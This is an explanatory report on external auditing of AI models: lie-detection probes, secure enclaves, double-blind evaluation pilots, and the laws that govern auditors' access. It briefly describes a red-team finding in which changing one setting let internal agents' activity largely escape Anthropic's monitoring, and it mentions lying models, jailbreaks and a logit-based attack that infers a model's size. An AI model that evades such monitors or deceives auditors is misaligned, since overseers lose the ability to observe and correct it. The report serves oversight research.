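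Academics can use models with public weights to develop methods for deeper audits. Extracting the hidden layers for the main lie-detection experiment took only 2.4 GPU-hours across all four models, though the larger ones needed two 80-gigabyte GPUs. The study's main runs used about 3,700 GPU-hours, or 38 days on four GPUs, mostly because the researchers trained far more probes than a real audit would need.

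The team could then give its method to an auditor with access to a closed model. The academics would supply statements covering several kinds of lie and the code for training the probe. The auditor would collect a few hundred transcripts and the activations from one hidden layer, train a new probe on that model, and return the scores. The academics should ask the auditor to use one kind of lie only for the final test. If the probe fails on that kind, high scores on the others are weak evidence that it can detect lies in general.

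## How can a model be opened to outsiders without leaking secrets?

Most developers won't show an outsider even a single hidden layer of a model. Much of their reluctance is reasonable, because each kind of access can leak secrets in a different way. Auditors also have secrets, and the company they are testing is often the one that most needs to be kept from seeing them.

### What companies fear

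The worst case is theft of the weights, because a thief would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. Remote audits add to the risk because the developer has to issue login credentials, which hackers could steal from an auditor with weaker security. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that such hackers might copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor.

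An auditor can also work out part of a model's design from its token probabilities. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If *h* is 8,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each list of 100,000 scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. An auditor who recovers the scores for 10,000 prompts will find that about 8,000 of the lists are enough to reconstruct the rest. That reveals *h*, which is a good clue to the model's size. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests that contracts could deal with this risk, and that developers might be able to detect the systematic queries the attack needs.

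Users' data can leak through logs and training data. An auditor who searches a chatbot's logs for bad medical advice will also read what patients typed, and European privacy law may forbid the company to share those messages. Bucknall and colleagues also mention a less respectable motive, that secrecy about training data can help a company defend itself against copyright claims.

Know-how is the hardest secret to protect, because auditors remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies could accidentally pass on what they have learned. For example, an auditor who asks a company's engineers why they skip a certain training step may reveal that a rival uses it.

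### What auditors need to hide

When an auditor tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer's servers receive every question as readable text. The developer can then train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those in a government's test of what a model knows about weapons.

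Auditors may also want to hide their methods, so that developers can't game the tests. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it runs the model itself and usually knows when a test is taking place.

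### Why privacy has to run both ways

Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem that arises when an evaluator needs something from a model's owner that the owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something from the evaluator that the evaluator wants to keep private.

The second overlap arises because a developer needs assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to get it is to watch everything the auditor types, but that reveals the test questions, which the developer has no legitimate need to see. Bucknall and colleagues argue that an audit is unreliable if either side's needs go unmet, because the auditor may have seen too little or the developer may have seen the test. They found that most proposals for secure audits protected only the developer. This probably reflects bargaining power, since a developer that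 dislikes an auditor's terms can refuse the audit.

One objection to secret tests is that developers can help auditors who share their methods. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give auditors more information about the model. Auditors might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would keep their independence. Another objection is that nobody can check the quality of a secret test, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping only the most sensitive tests private.

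### Interfaces that return only the answer

Under structured access, outsiders study a model or its data through a controlled interface without holding a copy. Developers offer a limited form of this when they let customers retrain a model on the developers' servers. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, goes further by letting an outsider submit a program that runs on private data and returns only the approved result.

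EleutherAI, a research group, tested PySyft with a private set of over 200,000 training documents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the documents mentioned three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones, and wrote a keyword search using mock data in the same format. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released a summary. The search found 79% of the relevant documents on a soil bacterium but only 60% of those on a respiratory virus, and 89% of the documents it flagged for the virus were irrelevant. An outsider who sees only a summary can easily miss errors like these.

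This method needs little computing and mainly takes staff time to review code. It protects the developer well but hardly protects the auditor, who could not verify that the search had run on the promised data and whose code the developer could read in full. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a similar project at the video platform Dailymotion and notes that in every deployment up to then, the owner could refuse any question.

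### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. An auditor can run questions on a developer's model inside the enclave without seeing the model's weights, and the developer can't see the questions.

An enclave's security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. The chip also computes a short fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key derived from the secret numbers. Changing one line of the software would change the fingerprint. Before sending anything, each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to run.

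This check helps only if both sides know what the software does, since a program that sent the questions to the developer would have a valid fingerprint too. But developers often want to hide some of the code that runs their models. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting developers hide lines that use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Estimates of how much enclaves slow a model down vary widely. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% from the chipmaker Nvidia. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured 35–63%, with the smallest loss when the model handled many requests at once. Most of the delay comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the GPU, so it depends on how often the two communicate.

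Reading activations requires a lot of this traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the running time of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, rose by 33–38% when activations were read, compared with about 7% in ordinary use. Even the higher figure would turn a ten-hour audit into one of less than 14 hours, which seems tolerable, though the figures come from a company that sells enclave hosting. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that changes to software and settings remove most of the slowdown on newer chips. The GLM-5.1 test showed that an enclave can run a large model, but that model's weights are public, so the test did not show whether a company would trust an enclave with its secrets.

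### The Gemini pilot

In 2024, OpenMined, the UK AISI and Anthropic ran the first trial of an enclave for an AI audit between two organisations. They used nothing secret, running GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of public biology data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people on a call spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

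*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had opened a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to double-blind evaluation by outside auditors. One auditor, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts were unpublished, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

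Google sent the model's weights into an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the auditors never saw the weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies.

Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge two important weaknesses in the pilot. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was inside. An enclave is normally secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company AVERI wanted to hide its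 questions from. Google would still have found it much harder to cheat than to read a log, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

### One question's path through an enclave

Suppose a university pharmacologist works with an auditor to test an unreleased chatbot on 300 questions about drug interactions. One question is whether someone who takes lithium can use ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to a toxic level.

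1. The developer provides a mock model that accepts the same inputs but returns invented answers. The pharmacologist uses it to write and debug the test on a university computer.
2. The auditor starts an enclave in a cloud that the developer doesn't own. The auditor and the developer both check its fingerprint.
3. The developer reads the pharmacologist's code, but not the questions, and confirms that it can return only answers and scores. The auditor checks the developer's code.
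4. Both sides approve, and the weights and questions travel into the enclave in encrypted form. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is fine for a headache, and the scoring code marks this as dangerous.
5. The enclave sends the pharmacologist all the answers and scores, and sends the developer only the total, 276 out of 300. It then shuts down and erases everything.

The pharmacologist now wants to know whether the chatbot failed to detect the danger or detected it and left it out of the answer. Finding out requires reading activations, which takes new code and another round of approval. Meanwhile, the developer knows the chatbot failed 24 questions but not which ones, so it can't fix the failures. The contract should therefore specify which failures the pharmacologist must disclose. The lithium answer could kill someone, so the pharmacologist should tell the developer about it before release,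 even though the question will then be useless in later tests.

### Cryptographic proofs

A developer could let an auditor test one model and then sell another. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out without an enclave. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. With each answer, it then supplies a mathematical proof that weights with this fingerprint produced that answer. The auditor can check the proof, and neither the proof nor the fingerprint reveals the weights. Such proofs would have exposed the swapped answers that were hard to detect in the experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho.

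Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that privacy tools like these probably had to become more efficient before anyone could use them reliably on large models. No frontier developer appears to have announced an audit that relies on them. In the schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, the developer also sees the whole audit, so the proofs don't hide the auditor's questions.

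### Reading rooms and contracts

Companies in other industries often protect secrets by controlling where and how outsiders see them. In US patent cases, experts may read a company's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, where they can't take copies and someone logs every visit. An AI developer could let auditors read training code in the same way, on company laptops and with an escort. A version of this is already in use at Anthropic, where METR's embedded team uses company computers. This arrangement makes copying difficult, but it takes staff time, and a company that logs which files an auditor opens can guess what the auditor suspects.

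Contracts are the cheapest safeguard and the only one that addresses know-how. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a similar waiting period before an embedded evaluator can join a developer's competitor. They argue that evaluators might then be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately. A waiting period is a good answer to the fear about know-how, but it doesn't cover an auditor who works for two rivals at once. Confidentiality agreements also can't override a court order. In one case, a judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

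### Scale, trust and staff

Beers and Toner concluded in 2025 that developers could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. Their conclusion was premature, since the only enclave test of a language model they described had used GPT-2. The Gemini pilot makes it more convincing, but only for audits that put questions to a fairly small model. The largest models need many GPUs, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal details of a model's design. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but says engineers still have to build and test the tools for examining a model's internals inside an enclave.

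Auditors will also have to trust someone, whether the chip manufacturer, the cloud provider or the person who checks the code. Using a cloud that the developer doesn't own, and letting several independent groups verify the software, would reduce the trust they need to place in any one party.

None of these tools can replace talking to staff or reading internal records freely. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe, changing a single setting made those systems mislabel an agent's activity, which then largely escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was outside the model, so an auditor could not have found it by putting secret questions to the model.

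## Which laws give auditors or academics a right to look inside?

METR could attack Anthropic's monitoring systems only because Anthropic had invited it in. As of December 2026, no law gives academics a right to examine the inside of a frontier model to answer their own research questions. The closest equivalent is a European procedure for obtaining data from large online platforms and search engines. Starting in 2028, Illinois will give hired auditors a right to company documents. Most of the other new rules either register auditors or record what companies have promised.

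| Rule | Status | What it creates | Right to private information | Could a university take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | In force | Access for researchers | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Yes, the procedure is meant for academics |
| EU AI Act | Inspection powers since August 2026 | Inspection by the European Commission | For the Commission and experts it appoints | Only through academics the Commission appoints |
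| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | A promise to use outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access | Yes, if a developer selects it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A duty to be audited | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Yes, if it has the expertise and no financial interest |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | A duty to be audited, and licences for some auditors | Materials, records, staff and systems | Yes, most easily as a subcontractor |
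| New York City Local Law 144 | In force since 2023 | A duty to audit hiring software | None | Yes, if it is independent |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by 2028 | Official designation of auditors | None | Yes, the law names academic institutions |
| California AB 1405 | Register due by 2029 | Compulsory registration of auditors | None | Probably |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Signed in June 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved auditors | Companies take part voluntarily | Possibly |
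| White House Accord | Voluntary | A promise to hire an auditor | None | Yes, if a company hires it |

### The European right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets "vetted researchers" obtain private data from online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research has to concern systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The procedure opened in October 2025 and works as follows:

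1. The researcher reads the overview of available data that each platform has to publish, then applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The final decision rests with the coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base, which is often Ireland.
2. The application has to show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. It also discloses who is paying for the research and commits the researcher to publishing the results free of charge.
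3. The coordinator checks that the request is "necessary for, and proportionate to" the purposes of the research.
4. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. Either it does not have the data, or sharing them would create a serious risk to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative.
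6. The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days. The platform then provides access, if necessary in a controlled environment that limits copying.

The main advantage of this procedure is that a regulator, rather than the company, settles disputes. In the 2020 election study, Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom, and the academics had no one to appeal to. Under Article 40, Meta would have to justify a refusal to the coordinator. But Article 40 covers only data, so it would not have let the academics run their experiments on users' feeds.

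*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI audits. The auditor would record each request and the reason for it. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If information was still missing, the auditor could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass an audit by withholding information.

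Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to an AI chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, it would probably not give academics access to the model's weights or activations. The Act requires companies to explain how their algorithms work, but only to regulators.

### The gap in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models directly, but it has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 40. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper by David Hartmann and co-authors, pointed this out and argued that academics and civil society need their own access. Official audits check whether a company complies with a law, while outside researchers look for harm that the law may not have anticipated. The paper called for amendments to give outsiders access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems such as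 software that screens job applicants. It also proposed extending the DSA's right of access to nonprofits and investigative journalists.

The gap appears to remain, because the AI Act gives the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models to the Commission, which has been able to use it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale, or fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

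Academics can take part in these inspections if the Commission invites them. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific advisory panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel can also alert the Commission to a suspected risk and ask it to demand information from a developer. An academic appointed to evaluate a model might see more than any university researcher has so far, especially if the EU adopts the draft rule that would let officials demand model weights. But the Commission would decide what to investigate, and confidentiality rules would limit what the academic could publish.

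Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a product manipulates teenagers. If the product is a large social network, the psychologist can choose the question, apply for the data and publish the answer. If it is a chatbot that the Commission has not designated, the psychologist can test the public version, ask the company for help, or hope the Commission takes up the same question.

### Illinois: a duty to be audited

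Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither state required an annual audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. From January 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that it has complied.

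The auditor has a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. This would support a request for internal test results or records of release decisions. But the law mentions only materials, not interviews with staff or use of the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs both to check whether the company follows its framework, and a company could argue that documents are enough.

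The company may also impose security rules, including bans on copying documents or taking notes, and the law does not require these restrictions to be proportionate. Such rules might be reasonable for a file describing a model's architecture. But if the company applied them to everything, a serious audit would be nearly impossible, because nobody can compare hundreds of test records from memory.

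A university could qualify as an auditor. The law does not restrict the type of organisation, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience in employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The bigger obstacle may be the ban on the auditor or developer having a "financial interest" in the other, a term the law does not define. A university whose endowment holds shares in Google's parent company would probably have one. It is less clear whether a research grant from a developer would count. An individual academic could avoid some of these problems by working for an audit firm, whose report would have to list everyone involved and any conflicts of interest.

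The audit would also leave out most of what academics study. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without human supervision, or a model escaping control. If a chatbot gave thousands of patients dangerous advice about lithium, one at a time, the harm would not meet this definition. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the new US laws and bills for concentrating on catastrophes and neglecting more common harms.

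Academics outside the audit team will learn only what the company publishes. The company must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. Academics cannot use the state's freedom of information law to get the unredacted report or any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state, because SB 315 exempts both.

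If a company refuses to hand over documents, only the state attorney general can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine would matter to a company with $500 million in revenue, but one with $50 billion might rather pay it than reveal something embarrassing.

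### The proposed federal law

A bill in Congress would give auditors much stronger rights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of review:

- **Compliance audits:** each year, a large developer would hire a third party to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. "Large" means at least $1 billion in spending on AI development and more than $50 million in revenue over three years.
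- **Ongoing assessments:** a very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, and report at least every six months. The thresholds are $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

A developer could pass the compliance audit by perfectly following a weak framework it had written itself. The IVO, by contrast, would have to decide whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, which is a much harder question and partly a political one.

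Both kinds of auditor would have a right to timely access to documents, records, staff and systems. For IVOs, the company's security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any important limits on its access. The IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold unfavorable findings.

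A university could apply for a licence, but it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which might be difficult if its computer science department depends on industry grants. Few universities would want the responsibility that comes with a licence. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make.

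Subcontracting would suit universities better. An IVO could give part of an assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, but would remain fully responsible for the result. The subcontractor would take on the IVO's duties for its part of the work, as with the flow-down clauses that Brundage and colleagues describe. A university virology group could, for example, design and score the biology tests without having to judge the company as a whole. The bill also provides for panels of experts on particular risks to advise on IVO licences.

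The bill would let the government raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models could fall outside the law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. It was still pending there in September.

### New York City's experience

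An audit requirement can fail when auditors have no power to obtain data, as New York City has shown. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results.

The audit mainly calculates impact ratios. If software selects 40% of men and 30% of women who apply, the ratio for women is 0.75 (30 divided by 40). In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The calculation is easy, but the auditor needs the applicants' results, sex and race, and Local Law 144 gives the auditor no right to demand this data. The law also makes the employer responsible for getting the audit done, although the company that sold the software may hold the data.

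*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The paper concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because the city had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt.

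*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for compliance. They found audit reports from only 18 (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%). This does not prove the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided they did not have to publish.

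The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Illinois avoids some of these problems because its law gives auditors a right to documents, sets penalties far higher than New York's maximum of $1,500 per violation, and uses a revenue test that makes it clearer which companies are covered. But the Illinois attorney general will still need to look for violations, because an auditor that depends on a company for next year's contract may not report that the company refused to hand over documents.

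Even an auditor with public authority can struggle to get data that someone else holds. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Auditor General asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an automated system. The agency relied on an outside contractor to answer such requests, and failed to provide complete and credible data on time. Kalkar and colleagues recommend requiring developers to share information with auditors who examine other organisations' use of their models. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for instance, cannot give an auditor the chatbot's training records if the developer never shared them.

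### Designation and registration

California has started by regulating auditors. In September 2026 it enacted two laws that will help companies find qualified auditors but don't require them to hire one.

SB 813 creates an official designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria covering an IVO's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an AI auditor as a "person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation", so a university could apply. An IVO may charge market rates as long as its fee doesn't depend on the result.

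The designation carries no right of access, so a university with the state's approval would still have to negotiate with each developer. Developers have one new reason to agree. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court may consider that the system passed an audit to a recognised standard. The audit would not settle the case, but a company's lawyers might still think it worth the cost.

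AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must first join a public register. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines an auditor as a "person, partnership, or corporation". It does not name universities, but they may still count because many are legally corporations. Academics who study a chatbot for their own research probably will not need to register, because the law covers only people who assess a system on behalf of someone else.

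Registered auditors have no right of access either, but their reports must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This rule is useful because it covers gaps caused by a company's refusal. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so the public may never read it.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from judging their own work, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for accountants. They cannot assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company, was responsible for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. The final version prohibits auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, but drops an earlier draft's ban on taking one for 12 months afterwards.

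In a smaller experiment, Connecticut's HB 5222 lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that companies will be able to earn seals of approval during the four-year pilot, and Kalkar and colleagues write that companies can use a seal as supporting evidence in civil cases. Participation is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an auditor's requests can stay out.

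The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) refers to the approved organisations as "entities", a term broad enough to include a university. It also notes that the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy, part of the University of Connecticut, will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. Academics there will therefore judge how well the auditors work, an unusual and probably valuable role. Two other states have moved more slowly. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and Ohio has a bill that would license them.

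### Promises

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. Following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way to show that they have done so. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign when the Code appeared in 2025.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models before release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and found no one qualified. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it also rewards developers for setting conditions that few evaluators can accept.

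The Code is more useful to academics after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. This is the closest AI equivalent of the DSA's right of access for researchers. But the developer selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes, and those it rejects have no coordinator to appeal to.

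The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less legal force. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for any ability to hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
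3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties or government supervision. It sets no qualifications for auditors, gives them no specific access and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. A company could keep the promise by hiring a university, a consulting firm or a close business partner.

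After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The order is odd, since an auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January to learn the company's minimum standards. The four weeks between the meeting and the hiring deadline are also too short for most universities to negotiate a contract, so the first auditors will probably be organisations that already work with the companies.

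### Raji's proposal

Deborah Raji, who co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*, proposed a way to combine qualified auditors with guaranteed access in 2021. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes its three parts:

- **Incident reports:** a national system would collect reports of harm from algorithms and help decide which systems to audit first.
- **An oversight board:** an independent body would certify auditors, set standards and supervise audits.
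- **Access through a regulator:** companies would have to give certified auditors data, with a regulator arranging it.

Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could do much of this. It already had legal powers to obtain information from companies and could share that access with qualified auditors. These auditors would include academics, journalists and civil society groups with no contract with the company. Companies had used anti-hacking laws and lawsuits against some of them, so Raji also proposed legal protection.

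Each part of the plan now exists somewhere, but no US law combines them. California will approve auditors but won't give them access, while auditors in Illinois will get access without prior approval. The FRONTIER Act would provide both approval and access, but only for auditors that the company hires. The DSA comes closest to Raji's idea because a regulator vets the researchers and secures the data for them, but it applies to platforms rather than AI models.

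A US law for AI models could copy the DSA's procedure almost unchanged. An academic would apply to a regulator with a question, a security plan and a list of the access needed. The regulator could then have a certified auditor run the tests, so the academic would not need to handle the model. The academic would choose the question, which none of the US audit laws allows.

### Objections to mandates

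Businesses object that audits cost too much, that there are too few good auditors and that trade secrets will leak.

The audits seem affordable for the companies. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a basic audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law at most 0.12% of its revenue, and a deeper, $1 million audit would cost it 0.2%. Staff time would add to the cost, though Charnock and colleagues suggest that shared standards and a dedicated liaison would reduce the burden.

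Costs could be a bigger problem for the state and for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency responsible for the register expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on it under an earlier version of the bill. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole amount, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Few university groups could afford that, so the state would probably have to subsidise the register or charge nonprofits less.

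The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of frontier companies. If several developers need an audit in the same year, some may hire whoever is available. According to Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that inconsistent audits would create distrust. New York's experience partly supports that warning. But the shortage is also a reason to train more auditors and bring in academics before 2028, since a market for good audits is unlikely to develop while nobody is required to buy them.

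Industry also objected to the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the data that developers would have to share. The risk to trade secrets is real, but every law that grants access also lets companies protect them. The Illinois law may protect them too much, because the company chooses the restrictions and the auditor has no quick way to challenge them. The DSA handles this better by requiring the company to explain the danger, suggest an alternative and accept the regulator's decision.

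## What protects researchers who test a model uninvited?

Most academics have no audit contract and no legal right to company data, so they test publicly available models, usually without asking the company. Companies tolerate much of this work, but they can stop it at any time, and researchers often can't tell beforehand which tests will get their accounts closed.

### What the terms forbid

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, a contract that normally lists forbidden uses. Safety researchers often have to do what these terms forbid. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone write a scam, a researcher has to ask it to, and may then try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards.

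Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization". If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or close their account. A banned user may not return under another account. The new version also bans sustained and needless cruelty toward models, but Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that this rule does not cover testing and research.

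Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They concluded that the terms would prohibit research on breaking through safeguards, whether or not the researcher called it red teaming. Some rules also affect social scientists. Anthropic bans building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI bans national security uses without its approval, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to apply for it. They did not interview researchers, so their work doesn't show what research the companies have actually stopped.

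### Losing the account

Account suspension is the most likely penalty. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near-copies of existing pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening a new account is difficult because Midjourney also blocks their credit cards and email addresses.

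Southen co-wrote the paper, and the other authors also work in this field, so they have a stake in the outcome. They withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so it is hard to judge how common suspensions are. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But an academic may use one account for several projects, and fear of losing it can push people toward safer topics.

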